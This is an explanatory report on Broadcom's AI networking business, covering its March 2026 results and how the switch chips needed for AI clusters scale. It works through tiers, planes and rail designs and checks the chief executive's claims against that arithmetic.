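# Broadcom's AI networking chips and their part in its 2026 growth outlook

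## What Broadcom reported in March 2026, and how an AI cluster is wired

Broadcom is an American company that designs semiconductors and sells infrastructure software. Its accelerators and networking chips go into the data centers where companies train and run AI models. Accelerators do the arithmetic. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, with AMD as a rival supplier. Broadcom works with individual customers to design custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, such as Google's TPU. Networking chips carry data between the accelerators in a cluster, a group of thousands of machines that work together on one model.

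On March 4, 2026, Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $8.4 billion for its fiscal first quarter, which ended on February 1. That was 106% more than a year earlier and slightly more than the $8.2 billion that chief executive Hock Tan had forecast in December, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. Tan credited both custom accelerators and networking. On the call with analysts that day, he said networking revenue had grown 60% and made up one third of AI revenue, or about $2.8 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026). Custom accelerators, the other two thirds, had grown 140%.

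Networking therefore grew more slowly than the rest of Broadcom's AI business that quarter. Based on the growth rates, it had brought in about $1.75 billion a year earlier, or about 43% of AI revenue at the time, and it contributed only about a quarter of the $4.3 billion increase in AI revenue over the year.

For the next quarter, however, Broadcom expected AI revenue of $10.7 billion, and Tan expected networking to reach 40% of it. Networking revenue would then rise by $1.5 billion in three months, to about $4.3 billion, while accelerator revenue would rise by about $0.8 billion. After that, he expected networking's share to move between 33% and 40%. In June, Tan said the actual share for the quarter was "almost 40%", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

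Tan also said that Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of AI revenue in 2027 from "just chips", which he said included switch chips and the signal processors used in optical links as well as XPUs. The distinction mattered because Broadcom had also taken orders for complete racks. In December, CRN reported, Tan had described a $10 billion order from the AI company Anthropic as one for racks of TPUs. Tan did not say how much of the 2027 chip revenue would come from networking. If the range of 33% to 40% still held then, networking would bring in at least $33 billion, well above Broadcom's total AI revenue of $20 billion in fiscal 2025.

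He gave four reasons for the growth in networking:

- Tomahawk 6, the first switch chip on the market to handle about 100 terabits per second, was winning orders from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers.
- Broadcom's 200-gigabit SerDes, the circuits that send data off a chip and receive it, were winning orders from the same buyers.
- Demand was strong for its digital signal processors (DSPs) for 1.6-terabit optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back.
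- Inside the rack, the same SerDes let customers keep using copper cable as their clusters grow, where optical links would cost more and use much more power.

Tan concluded that Broadcom was "clearly gaining share in networking". His evidence was the company's lead in products, which is a reason to expect its share to rise but not a measurement of any increase.

### What counts as AI networking revenue

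Broadcom doesn't report AI networking revenue separately. Its two segments are semiconductor solutions ($12.5 billion in the March results) and infrastructure software ($6.8 billion). Estimates of its AI networking revenue rely on the approximate share of AI revenue that Tan gives on each earnings call. At the March level of revenue, one percentage point of that share is worth $84 million.

The closest thing to an official product list is in Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for fiscal 2025. There the company names its AI semiconductor products as XPUs, Ethernet switching and routing chips, network interface cards, physical layer devices, optical components, and racks and systems based on the XPUs. Without the XPUs and the racks, what remains is roughly AI networking. (Ethernet is the public standard on which most computer networks run. Physical layer devices are the chips that put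 Ethernet data onto a copper wire or an optical fiber and recover it at the other end.)

It is less clear exactly which products count as AI networking. Broadcom classifies its PCI Express switches, which connect the components inside a server, under servers and storage. But Tan included them when he went through the AI networking orders in December, along with DSPs, lasers and a backlog of more than $10 billion for AI switches. The annual report also has an end market called "Networking Connectivity", which is much broader than AI networking because it includes the custom accelerators too. Broadcom says the products in that market can serve both AI and non-AI work, so the same model of switch chip may or may not count as AI revenue, presumably depending on where the buyer installs it.

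Investors care about the split partly because the two businesses earn different margins. Kirsten Spears, then chief financial officer, said on the June call that custom chips carry lower margins and AI networking has "very rich" ones.

Today's Broadcom is the product of many mergers and traces its origins to AT&T's Bell Labs, Lucent and Hewlett-Packard. Morningstar's *Broadcom Inc* describes the chip business as a combination of Avago Technologies and an older company named Broadcom. The storage-chip maker LSI, the storage-network company Brocade and the software companies CA and VMware also became part of the company. Broadcom is mainly a "fabless" designer, so other companies' factories make most of its chips. Its fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to October 31, and it will report results for the last quarter of fiscal 2026 on December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs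 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026).

### Why accelerators need a network

A large model does not fit on one accelerator. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which software can use about four fifths, so holding the model takes 13 GPUs. Training takes far more, because the GPUs must also store intermediate values for every parameter and finish in a reasonable time. Xu and colleagues estimate that finishing in 60 days takes about 18,500 H100s. Meta reported using more than 16,000. The largest model with a published size mentioned in the paper, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as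 many as Llama 3.1 405B.

How much the accelerators communicate depends on how engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model, train it on different data and then synchronize their copies. Tensor parallelism splits single operations across several accelerators. Each computes part of the result and needs the other parts before the next operation can begin, so any network delay leaves the chips idle. Expert parallelism, which suits models made of many specialized sub-networks, sends each piece of text to the accelerators that hold the relevant sub-networks and brings the results back. This traffic is uneven and hard to predict. Tensor and expert parallelism are the main reason accelerators need a much faster network to their closest neighbors than to the rest of the cluster.

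### Switch chips, ports, lanes and radix

Connecting every accelerator directly to every other one soon becomes impractical as their number grows. With 72 accelerators, it would take 2,556 links, and each accelerator would need 71 connectors. Instead, the accelerators connect to a switch, which passes data between them. The data travels in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address. The switch chip receives a packet on one port, reads the address and forwards the packet through another port.

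Inside a chip, data moves along many slow parallel wires. At the chip's edge, a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) combines the data into one fast serial signal, and a matching SerDes at the far end splits it up again. Each serial path is called a lane, and a port has one or more lanes. A port's bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry per second, usually measured in gigabits, and a switch chip's bandwidth is the total across its ports.

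The radix is the number of ports that the chip offers at a given speed. Tomahawk 5, the predecessor of Tomahawk 6, has a total bandwidth of 51.2 terabits per second, and Broadcom's *High Performance Ethernet* (2025) gives four ways to divide it:

| Speed of each port | Lanes of 100 gigabits in each port | Ports (radix) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second | 8 | 64 |
| 400 gigabits per second | 4 | 128 |
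| 200 gigabits per second | 2 | 256 |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1 | 512 |

Each row multiplies out to the same 51.2 terabits. An operator can choose a few fast connections or many slow ones. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched for 1.6TbE Generation* points out that with slower ports and a larger radix, the network can have fewer layers of switches. Tomahawk 6, which began shipping in volume on March 12, doubles the total to 102.4 terabits, with either 512 lanes of 200 gigabits or 1,024 lanes of 100 gigabits (Broadcom, 2026).

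### Inside the rack: the scale-up network

Accelerators sit in racks, cabinets about the height of a person. The scale-up network connects the accelerators in one rack, or a small group of racks, so tightly that software can treat them almost as a single machine. It typically connects about 100 accelerators, according to TechTarget. Each accelerator can read and write the others' memory directly, without first packaging the data as a message. The network's main task is to keep latency, the delay before data arrives, as low as possible. It also needs far more bandwidth than the network outside it: ten times as much, according to Gilad Shainer, senior vice president of networking at Nvidia, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner*.

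The distances are short enough for copper, which has an advantage at that range because an optical link uses power to generate light before it moves any data. In Nvidia's rack, the scale-up network, NVLink, has more than 5,000 coaxial cables and carries 130 terabytes per second between the GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*.

The rack is a convenient boundary for the scale-up network, but the network can extend beyond it. Xu and colleagues define the network by its performance, as the set of accelerators it can connect while sustaining the required bandwidth and latency, and they allow it to span several racks. Some builders in China already use two or three racks because export restrictions leave them with weaker chips, so they need more chips for the same computing power.

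Broadcom sells several products for this part of the cluster. Tomahawk Ultra is a switch chip with a delay of about 250 nanoseconds. Tomahawk 6 has a longer delay but enough lanes to connect 512 XPUs through a single chip. Broadcom also sells PCI Express switches. Its SerDes drive the copper cables, and its retimers receive signals that would otherwise fade before reaching the other end and send out clean copies.

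### Between racks: the scale-out network

The scale-out network carries data between racks, joining them into one cluster. A network interface card (NIC) in the server turns the data into packets, which then pass through several switches. Robin Grindley, a product line manager at Broadcom, told Semiconductor Engineering that the trip takes three or five hops. A packet goes up from the switch near its own rack to a higher tier, then back down to the switch near the destination rack, passing through three switches in a two-tier network or five in a three-tier network.

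With so many stops, congestion causes more trouble than the delay of any single switch. Accelerators often work in step, so thousands of expensive chips may wait while a sender resends one lost packet. Designers of scale-out networks therefore concentrate on preventing losses and keeping delay consistent.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a real cluster of this kind, a 150-megawatt site with five buildings and Nvidia GB200 racks. Two racks of 36 GPUs form each scale-up network of 72. Three levels of switches join the racks, and a separate Ethernet network handles general traffic. The builders chose this arrangement mainly to give each GPU 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) per second of scale-out bandwidth, equal to one 800-gigabit port and twice as much as in the reference design. For a seller of network chips, this means that the number of accelerators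 in a cluster does not alone determine how much networking the owner buys.

Tomahawk 6 is Broadcom's main switch chip for the scale-out network. Broadcom's March 12 product overview (Broadcom, 2026) also lists Thor Ultra, a NIC that runs at 800 gigabits per second. Most of the longer links run over optical fiber, and Broadcom sells DSPs and lasers for the transceivers on those links. It also offers a version of Tomahawk 6 with co-packaged optics, in which the converters between electrical and optical signals sit in the same package as the switch chip instead of in plug-in modules.

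### Between data centers: the scale-across network

A cluster can outgrow its site, usually because the site can't supply enough electricity. Shainer says one location may have enough power for 100,000 to 300,000 servers, but a million would have to be split between locations. The scale-across network connects these sites so they can run one job together. It resembles a scale-out network over a longer distance, but congestion control has to work differently because warnings take longer to reach the sender, which has sent more data by then. Broadcom's product for this is Jericho 4, a routing chip with large packet buffers (memory that can hold packets until the path ahead is clear). Broadcom says it suits clusters of more than a million XPUs.

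### Why owners of Nvidia and AMD GPUs buy Broadcom chips

An Ethernet switch forwards packets from GPUs and XPUs alike, as long as the NIC follows the standard. StorageReview lists Tomahawk 6 as compatible with any NIC or XPU Ethernet endpoint. Broadcom can therefore sell switches to companies that have never ordered an accelerator from it. Tan said in March that hyperscalers were buying Tomahawk 6 whether they used XPUs or GPUs. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, repeated this in September in Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* and added that some GPU clusters now also use Broadcom's Ethernet chips in the scale-up network.

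The scale-up market is harder for Broadcom to enter. Nvidia connects the GPUs in its racks with NVLink and its own NVSwitch chips, and AMD has its own scale-up link, Infinity Fabric. Another scale-up standard, UALink, competes with Ethernet, although most versions of it use the same kind of SerDes as Ethernet. Broadcom has a better chance in the scale-out network, but Nvidia competes directly there too. Nvidia long promoted InfiniBand, a different type of network, and then built an Ethernet version for AI because, as Shainer explains, many customers had already invested in Ethernet and did not know InfiniBand. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that this Ethernet system already runs in multiple large training clusters.

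An XPU order also does not guarantee that Broadcom will sell the switches around it. Google, Broadcom's longest-standing XPU customer, connects TPUs within the scale-up network through its own Inter-Chip Interconnect and uses Ethernet for scale-out.

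## Why a larger cluster needs more network chips

Hock Tan usually attributes the growth in AI networking to larger clusters. In September 2025 he said that customers were facing challenges as they scaled beyond 100,000 accelerators, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Tan*. A larger cluster needs more network chips in total, since every accelerator needs a port. But whether network sales grow faster than accelerator sales depends on how many network chips each accelerator needs. That number stays flat over wide ranges of cluster size, jumps at certain thresholds, and falls when better switch chips come out.

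### What the accelerators send each other

In data parallelism, each accelerator has its own copy of the model and its own gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. To keep the copies synchronized, the accelerators perform an all-reduce, which combines their gradients and leaves every accelerator with the same combined list.

The simplest method is for every accelerator to send its whole list to every other one, so each sends N − 1 times the size of the list. With thousands of accelerators that is hopeless. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, describe a widely used alternative, the ring. The accelerators form a circle and cut the data, of size M, into N equal pieces. At every step, each accelerator passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers. After N − 1 steps, each accelerator holds one finished piece. The finished pieces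 then travel around the circle for another N − 1 steps, until every accelerator has all of them. Each one has now sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size M/N:

**Data sent per accelerator = 2(N − 1)/N × M**

Each accelerator sends 1.75 times M, the size of the gradients, in a group of 8 and 1.998 times M in a group of 1,000, and the amount never reaches 2M. Avesani and colleagues use the example of a small model with 256 megabytes of gradients. Each accelerator would send 448 megabytes in a group of 8 and just under 512 megabytes in a group of 100,000. The total for N accelerators, 2(N − 1)M, grows with the cluster, but so does the number of ports that share the load.

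Measurements from training runs of Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, fit this picture. *NIXT* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring this kind of traffic, reports that the total volume of communication grew with the number of GPUs, while the median bandwidth of large transfers changed only slightly between 16 and 2,048 GPUs.

A single ring of 131,072 accelerators would take 262,142 steps, each with its own delay. A branching tree would need about 34 steps for the same total traffic, which is why trees suit small messages and rings suit large ones. As a cluster grows, delay becomes a problem sooner than bandwidth per accelerator does.

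Tensor parallelism also relies on all-reduces, but it needs them far more often than data parallelism, which needs only one per update. In the example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs combine about 50 megabytes twice in every layer during the forward pass and twice during the backward pass, or once every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different accelerators, and each accelerator passes its results only to the next.

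Engineers therefore try to keep tensor-parallel traffic inside the scale-up network and let data-parallel and pipeline traffic cross the scale-out network. *MonkeyTree* (2026) gives traffic amounts for two models on 128 GPUs. Tensor parallelism produced the most traffic, but that traffic stayed inside the servers. In the data center network, data-parallel traffic was 7.5 times pipeline traffic for Llama 3 70B and 29.4 times for GPT-3.

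Expert parallelism loads the network differently. Each token (a word or part of a word) has to travel to the right experts, which are sub-networks of the model, and back. As *ZipCCL* (2026) explains, this takes "all-to-all" exchanges, in which any accelerator in the group may need to send data to any other.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek calculates how network bandwidth limits the speed of its own model. The calculation assumes that each accelerator handles 32 tokens at a time and that every token goes to nine experts. The two exchanges move about 6 megabytes per accelerator in each layer, which takes 121 microseconds over a 400-gigabit link. Over the model's 61 layers, that limits output to about 67 tokens per second for each user. At the scale-up speed of Nvidia's GB200 rack, which is 18 times as fast, the limit would be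 about 1,200. These are theoretical best cases, but they show why expert parallelism makes buyers want more bandwidth for each accelerator, whatever the size of the cluster.

The data an accelerator sends depends mostly on the model and on how engineers divide the model. Cluster size matters because the same data has to pass through more switches in a large network.

### Why the number of chips jumps with each tier

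Suppose a builder has switch chips with k ports and wants a full-bandwidth network, in which any half of the machines can send to the other half at full speed. A single switch connects k machines.

To connect more, the builder adds a second tier. Each switch in the bottom tier now uses half its ports for machines and half for links to the top, so that as much data can leave upward as comes in from below. A top switch points all k of its ports downward and can join k bottom switches. With k/2 machines under each of them, the network holds k × k/2 machines. Every further tier multiplies the maximum by k/2, so for L tiers:

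**Largest number of machines = 2 × (k/2)^L**

The number of chips follows from counting ports. Every tier below the top needs two ports per machine, one facing down and one facing up. The top tier needs only one. That makes 2L − 1 ports per machine, and since each chip has k ports:

**Switch chips per machine = (2L − 1)/k**

For a chip with 128 ports, the results are:

| Tiers | Largest number of machines | Chips per 1,000 machines |
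|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 524,288 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 33,554,432 | 54.7 |

The number of switch chips per accelerator stays the same as a cluster grows, unless the network needs another tier. An owner who goes from 10,000 accelerators to 500,000 without adding a tier buys 50 times as many switch chips. Going from one tier to two triples the number of chips per accelerator, and going from two to three raises it by two thirds.

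Published designs match the formula. Zhao and colleagues list 5,120 switches for 65,536 machines, using three tiers of 64-port switches. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for 800,000 GPUs, half of a hypothetical $100 billion project split between two sites. That network needs four tiers and 87,500 switches, also with 64 ports each.

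Their example also shows why owners try hard to avoid another tier. The 2.4 million links between the switches are mostly too long for cheap copper cable, and they estimate that the optical links alone would cost about $5 billion. That would use up the site's whole networking budget, which they set at the customary 10% of its cost. More tiers also mean more delay. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a Meta network for more than 100,000 GPUs, a message to another rack in the same zone of the building has 7 times the latency of one within the rack. The latency is 15 times as high for a message to another zone and 30 times as high for one to another building.

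### A worked example: 131,072 accelerators

A switch chip with the bandwidth of Tomahawk 6, 102.4 terabits per second, can provide 128 ports at 800 gigabits per second each. If each accelerator has one 800-gigabit connection to the scale-out network, two tiers of these chips can connect at most 8,192 accelerators. A cluster of 131,072 accelerators therefore needs three tiers, which require 5 × 131,072 / 128 = 5,120 chips.

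The same chip can also provide 512 ports of 200 gigabits each. Two tiers of these 512-port switches can connect 2 × 256², or 131,072, accelerators. Each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection must then be split into four 200-gigabit connections, each to a separate network called a plane. One plane needs 3 × 131,072 / 512 = 768 chips, so four planes need 3,072. This is 40% fewer chips than before, with the same total bandwidth for the accelerators.

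The two-tier design also has the equivalent of two 800-gigabit links per accelerator, including the links to the accelerators themselves, compared with three in the three-tier network, so the two-tier design needs a third fewer optical parts.

OpenAI and Microsoft already build their largest training clusters this way. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, and its authors work at those two companies and at AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia. Using chips from the older 51.2-terabit generation as 64-port switches, a three-tier network can connect only 65,536 accelerators. Using the same chips as 512-port switches, with 100-gigabit ports, a network with eight planes can connect 131,072 in two tiers. The paper finds that the two-tier design needs three fifths as many switches and two thirds as many optical parts as a three-tier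 network, which matches the formula.

Using several planes requires changes to software and network cards. Conventional protocols send all the packets of a transfer along one path, which would leave most of the planes idle. Araujo and colleagues use a new protocol, MRC, in which the network card spreads the packets of each transfer over typically 128 to 256 paths across all planes and stops using any path that loses packets. Planes also reduce the damage from a broken link. Losing one link between the two tiers reduces a machine's capacity by about 3% in a network with 800-gigabit ports and 0.4% in one with 100-gigabit ports. OpenAI has run training jobs on 75,000 GPUs over such a network.

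The calculation becomes simpler if the ports drop out of it. With N accelerators, a bandwidth of B for each and a total bandwidth of C per switch chip:

**Number of switch chips = (2L − 1) × N × B / C**

More accelerators, more bandwidth for each and more tiers all raise the number of chips. A better chip lowers it in two ways: its higher bandwidth C means that fewer chips carry the same traffic, and its larger number of ports may save a tier. The four ways to connect the 131,072 accelerators compare as follows:

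| Bandwidth of the switch chip | Ports per chip | Planes | Tiers | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 terabits per second | 64 of 800 gigabits | 1 | 4 | 14,336 |
| 51.2 terabits per second | 512 of 100 gigabits | 8 | 2 | 6,144 |
| 102.4 terabits per second | 128 of 800 gigabits | 1 | 3 | 5,120 |
| 102.4 terabits per second | 512 of 200 gigabits | 4 | 2 | 3,072 |

With 800-gigabit ports, the newer chip cuts the number of chips needed by 64%, because it has twice the bandwidth and also removes a tier of the network. In a network split into planes, it cuts the number by half. A supplier that doubles its chip's bandwidth must therefore charge at least twice as much per chip, or its revenue from a cluster of the same size and speed will fall. Revenue growth has to come from more accelerators, more bandwidth for each, or a higher price per chip.

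In June 2025, Tan promoted Tomahawk 6 by saying that it lets customers connect more than 100,000 accelerators in two tiers instead of three, according to CRN's *AI Semiconductors, VMware Driving Broadcom To New Heights*. The calculation supports this claim for 200-gigabit ports, since a 51.2-terabit chip has only 256 such ports and could connect at most 32,768 accelerators in two tiers. But the number of tiers also depends on port speed and the number of planes. Tomahawk 6 still needs three tiers with 800-gigabit ports, and its predecessor could already connect more than 100,000 accelerators in two tiers with eight planes.

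### The scale-up network and "five to 10 times"

Inside the rack there is usually only one tier, so the factor 2L − 1 is 1, its minimum, but each accelerator has much more bandwidth. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) gives 7.2 terabits per second for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, nine times as much as an 800-gigabit scale-out connection.

If both networks use the 102.4-terabit chip, the scale-up network needs 7.2 / 102.4 = 0.070 chips per accelerator, three times the 3 × 0.8 / 102.4 = 0.023 needed for a two-tier scale-out network. For the 131,072 accelerators, that would mean about 9,200 scale-up chips in addition to the 3,072 for scale-out. The scale-up total would be slightly higher in practice because each rack needs a whole number of chips.

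One tier is enough because each accelerator spreads its lanes over many switch chips. Each accelerator needs 36 lanes to carry 7.2 terabits at 200 gigabits per lane. Thirty-six chips with 512 ports each could connect 512 accelerators, with one lane from every accelerator to every chip. Gherghescu and colleagues similarly describe Nvidia's NVSwitch arrangement as a single-tier network with multiple planes.

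Modeling of a 100-trillion-parameter training run suggests why buyers pay for so much bandwidth. If the scale-up links ran at only 800 gigabits per second, a conventional model would spend more than 40% of each training step waiting for the network, and a mixture-of-experts model more than 75%. With links of several terabits per second, the wait would fall to between 5% and 20%.

Tan has given a higher ratio than three. On the June 2025 call he said that the density of switches in scale-up was "five to 10 times more than in scale-out", CRN reported. He called it a pleasant surprise and the reason that networking had kept its 40% share of AI revenue when he had expected the share to drop. He did not explain how he had arrived at the range, but a few plausible changes to the scale-out side of the comparison are enough to reach it:

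| Scale-out network used for comparison | Scale-up chips for each scale-out chip |
|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per accelerator, three tiers | 1.8 |
| 800 gigabits, two tiers | 3 |
| 800 gigabits, two tiers, upper links oversubscribed 2.8 to 1 | 5.3 |
| 400 gigabits, two tiers | 6 |
| 400 gigabits, two tiers, upper links oversubscribed 2.8 to 1 | 10.5 |

Slower network cards are the most likely explanation. Clusters at the time commonly used 400-gigabit cards. DeepSeek used them, as do two of the four clusters that Araujo and colleagues tested.

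Oversubscription means giving the upper part of the network less bandwidth than the machines below could use. The 2.8-to-1 ratio comes from Si and colleagues, although Meta applies it to the top of a three-tier network and the table applies it to two tiers. A third possibility is a scale-up switch chip with half the bandwidth, which would double every figure in the table.

Mixing one-way and two-way bandwidth could also produce a figure in Tan's range. Suppliers often quote scale-up bandwidth for both directions together, which gives 14.4 terabits for the same Nvidia GPU, while a network card's 800 gigabits covers only one direction. Comparing the two without correcting for this gives six scale-up chips for each scale-out chip, when the real ratio is three.

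So Tan's range is reasonable for 400-gigabit clusters and too high for full-bandwidth clusters with 800-gigabit cards. Even at a ratio of three, the scale-up network is the larger market for switch chips, but it is also harder for Broadcom to enter.

Larger scale-up groups don't necessarily increase sales of scale-out chips, because they give a cluster's owner less reason to pay for a faster network between groups. In the model of Wang and colleagues, raising the scale-out bandwidth from 100 to 400 gigabits per second improved training time by 35.9% when the scale-up groups had 8 GPUs, but by only 8.0% when they had 256.

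### Designs that need fewer switches

All these counts are for networks in which any accelerator can reach any other at full speed, which training rarely requires. Wang and colleagues, at MIT and Meta, calculated the traffic for training language models of up to 1 trillion parameters on up to 3,072 GPUs. More than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 75% of the data, and that traffic stayed inside the servers. Almost all the rest passed between GPUs in the same position in different servers, such as the first GPU in each.

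Builders call such a set of GPUs a rail. Large clusters often connect each rail to its own switches and join the rails through an upper tier of switches called the spine. The rail-only design removes the spine. To send data to a different rail, a GPU first passes it over the scale-up network to a neighboring GPU on that rail, which sends it on through that rail's switches.

Each rail is a much smaller network than the whole cluster, so it needs fewer tiers. Wang and colleagues calculate that 32,768 GPUs would need 256 128-port switches instead of 1,280. Across the cluster sizes and switches they considered, the network's cost fell by 38% to 77% and its power use by 37% to 75%. They estimated that conventional models would train just as fast. For mixture-of-experts models, the detour through the scale-up network would slow all-to-all exchanges by 8.2% to 11.2%. Those exchanges made up 27%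 of the traffic in their example.

The training speeds are estimates from an analytical model, which was within 1.8% of published results for the largest language model tested but 10.8% off for a small one. The largest savings also depend on very large scale-up groups. The switch counts are consistent with groups of 256 GPUs, where a rail has only 128 members and fits on a single switch. In racks of 72, a rail would have about 455 members and need two tiers, bringing the total to roughly 770 switches. The saving over 1,280 switches would then be 40% instead of 80%.

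Rails also make the cluster less flexible. If a GPU fails in a group with no spare, its work can't simply move to an idle GPU elsewhere.

DeepSeek has tested a related design. Each of the eight GPUs in a server has its own network card and its own plane, and data crosses between planes inside a server. With two tiers of 64-port switches, the network could grow to 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs $4,390 per connected machine, against $7,500 for a three-tier network. They trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs with both this network and a conventional one, and the speeds were nearly the same, at 272.80 billion tokens per day on this network and 272.52 billion on the conventional one. The test covers an eighth of the size that the design allows, but the much larger clusters of OpenAI and Microsoft make the result more convincing.

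DeepSeek also reduced the amount of traffic. Each token goes to eight specialized experts, which could sit in eight different servers. The company trained the model to choose experts in at most four servers and used the scale-up network to distribute the token within each one, so each token crosses the scale-out network no more than four times.

Gherghescu and colleagues, one of whom also works for Broadcom, combined rails and planes for their 800,000 GPUs, which cut the number of switch chips from 87,500 to 39,000. With a 102.4-terabit chip, the same combination could connect up to 36,864 accelerators, in racks of 72, through a single tier, because no rail would have more than 512 members. The full 36,864 would take 288 chips, a third of the number needed for two tiers.

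More radical proposals do without most switch chips. An optical circuit switch directs light from one fiber into another without reading the packets. It uses little energy and doesn't need to be replaced when the links get faster, but common types take up to about 10 milliseconds to change their connections. In *ACOS*, Amir, Krebs and colleagues (2026) propose a network of many small, cheap optical switches that change their connections during each training step as the accelerators move from one type of parallelism to the next. They estimate that it would cost 27% less than a network of packet switches at about 4,000 GPUs and 19% less at about 32,000. In their simulations, five of six models trained as fast as on an ideal packet network. The design still needs a transceiver on each link, so it would reduce sales of switch chips but not of the signal processors and lasers that Broadcom sells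 for transceivers.

Other proposals report larger savings. *RailX* (2025) reports that its bandwidth costs less than 10% as much as a conventional tiered network's. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) cites a design called InfiniteHBD, which replaces the scale-up switches and costs 31% as much as Nvidia's NVL72. Google has long connected the TPUs in its scale-up network directly to their neighbors, without packet switches. Even so, the 2026 paper calls the tiered full-bandwidth network the de facto standard for AI clusters.

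Owners seem willing to pay for bandwidth that a well-planned training run would not use. Araujo and colleagues want full bandwidth because it makes it easier to decide where in the cluster to run each job. Meta still economizes on the upper tier but has added capacity there. Si and colleagues report that it reduced oversubscription from 7:1 in its Llama 3 network to 2.8:1 in the newer one. If the lower tiers have full bandwidth, that change requires about 13% more switching capacity per GPU. The largest operators already use planes to reduce the number of tiers, but the savings from removing the spine or the packet switches remain mostly theoretical.

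### Growth in dollars and growth in share

Broadcom's sales of network chips could grow in dollars without growing as a share of AI spending. Dollar growth requires little more than an increase in the number of accelerators, as long as the price of a switch chip rises with its bandwidth. For the share to grow, owners have to spend more on the network for each accelerator, relative to what the accelerator costs. An extra tier, faster links or a move to switched networks inside the rack would raise that relative spending, while planes and rails would lower it.

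Market figures for early 2026 support both claims. In the first quarter, sales of Ethernet switches for data centers rose by 61% to about $10 billion, while server sales rose by 30.4% to $122.6 billion, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Morgan (2026), *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*. For every $100 spent on servers, buyers spent about $8.20 on these switches, up from about $6.60 a year earlier. The figures include non-AI equipment and leave out network cards, cables and InfiniBand. Morgan suspects that a good part of the increase reflects higher component prices, especially for memory, in which case the number of switches sold rose by less than the revenue from them.

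At Broadcom, networking's share of AI revenue has fallen before without its revenue falling. In the fiscal second quarter of 2025, networking was 40% of $4.4 billion in AI revenue, or about $1.8 billion. In the next quarter, XPUs rose to 65% of $5.2 billion, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That left 35% for networking, again about $1.8 billion. By the first quarter of fiscal 2026, networking's share had slipped to a third, but its revenue had risen by about $1 billion.

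In September 2025, Tan said he expected networking's share to fall in fiscal 2026 because four customers were buying more XPUs. His March forecast of 40% for the following quarter went against that expectation.

Broadcom's networking share also depends on whose accelerators the customer buys. When the owner of an Nvidia GPU cluster orders Tomahawk switches, all of that revenue counts as networking, so the share rises. When a customer orders XPUs and the switches to connect them, Broadcom earns more in total, but the share can fall.

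## Tomahawk 6: the switch chip between racks

Broadcom launched Tomahawk 6, its main switch chip for the scale-out network, on June 3, 2025 (Broadcom, 2025). Its bandwidth of 102.4 terabits per second was twice that of any other Ethernet switch then on the market. The company said that day the chip was "now shipping", but it was shipping samples for customers to test. Volume shipments followed in March 2026, about nine months later. Peter Del Vecchio, product manager for the Tomahawk family, had expected production within seven months, according to Gazettabyte.

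### A packet's path through the chip

Arista, a maker of network switches, describes the path through Tomahawk 5 in a white paper. Del Vecchio calls Tomahawk 6 an evolution of its predecessor rather than a complete change, so the steps should be much the same:

1. A SerDes at the edge of the chip recovers the data from the cable and passes it to the core.
2. A parser picks the addresses and other fields out of the header, the label at the front of the packet.
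3. The chip looks up the destination address in its tables and finds the port that leads there. In a large network there are often several equally good ports, and a load-balancing function picks one.
4. Filters discard packets that the operator's rules forbid.
5. The packet joins a queue in the buffer, the chip's own memory. A memory management unit controls when each packet leaves and what happens when a queue grows too long.
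6. The output side updates the header, and another SerDes sends the packet on its way.

In Arista's tests, a packet took about 650 nanoseconds to pass through a Tomahawk 5 switch. The chip can save time by starting to send a packet before all of it has arrived, a method called cut-through forwarding.

The number of packets makes this work difficult. A hardware pipeline can take in at most one packet per clock cycle, or roughly a billion per second, according to *Flexible Packet Processing Pipelines* (Yeluri, 2024). The smallest Ethernet packets occupy 672 bits on the wire, including the gap between packets, so a 102.4-terabit chip could receive 152 billion of them per second. Even with 1,500-byte packets, it could receive 8.4 billion per second. Switch chips therefore run many pipelines in parallel, and Tomahawk 5 has 32 on its input side. Usually only the header goes through the pipeline,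 while the full packet waits in memory.

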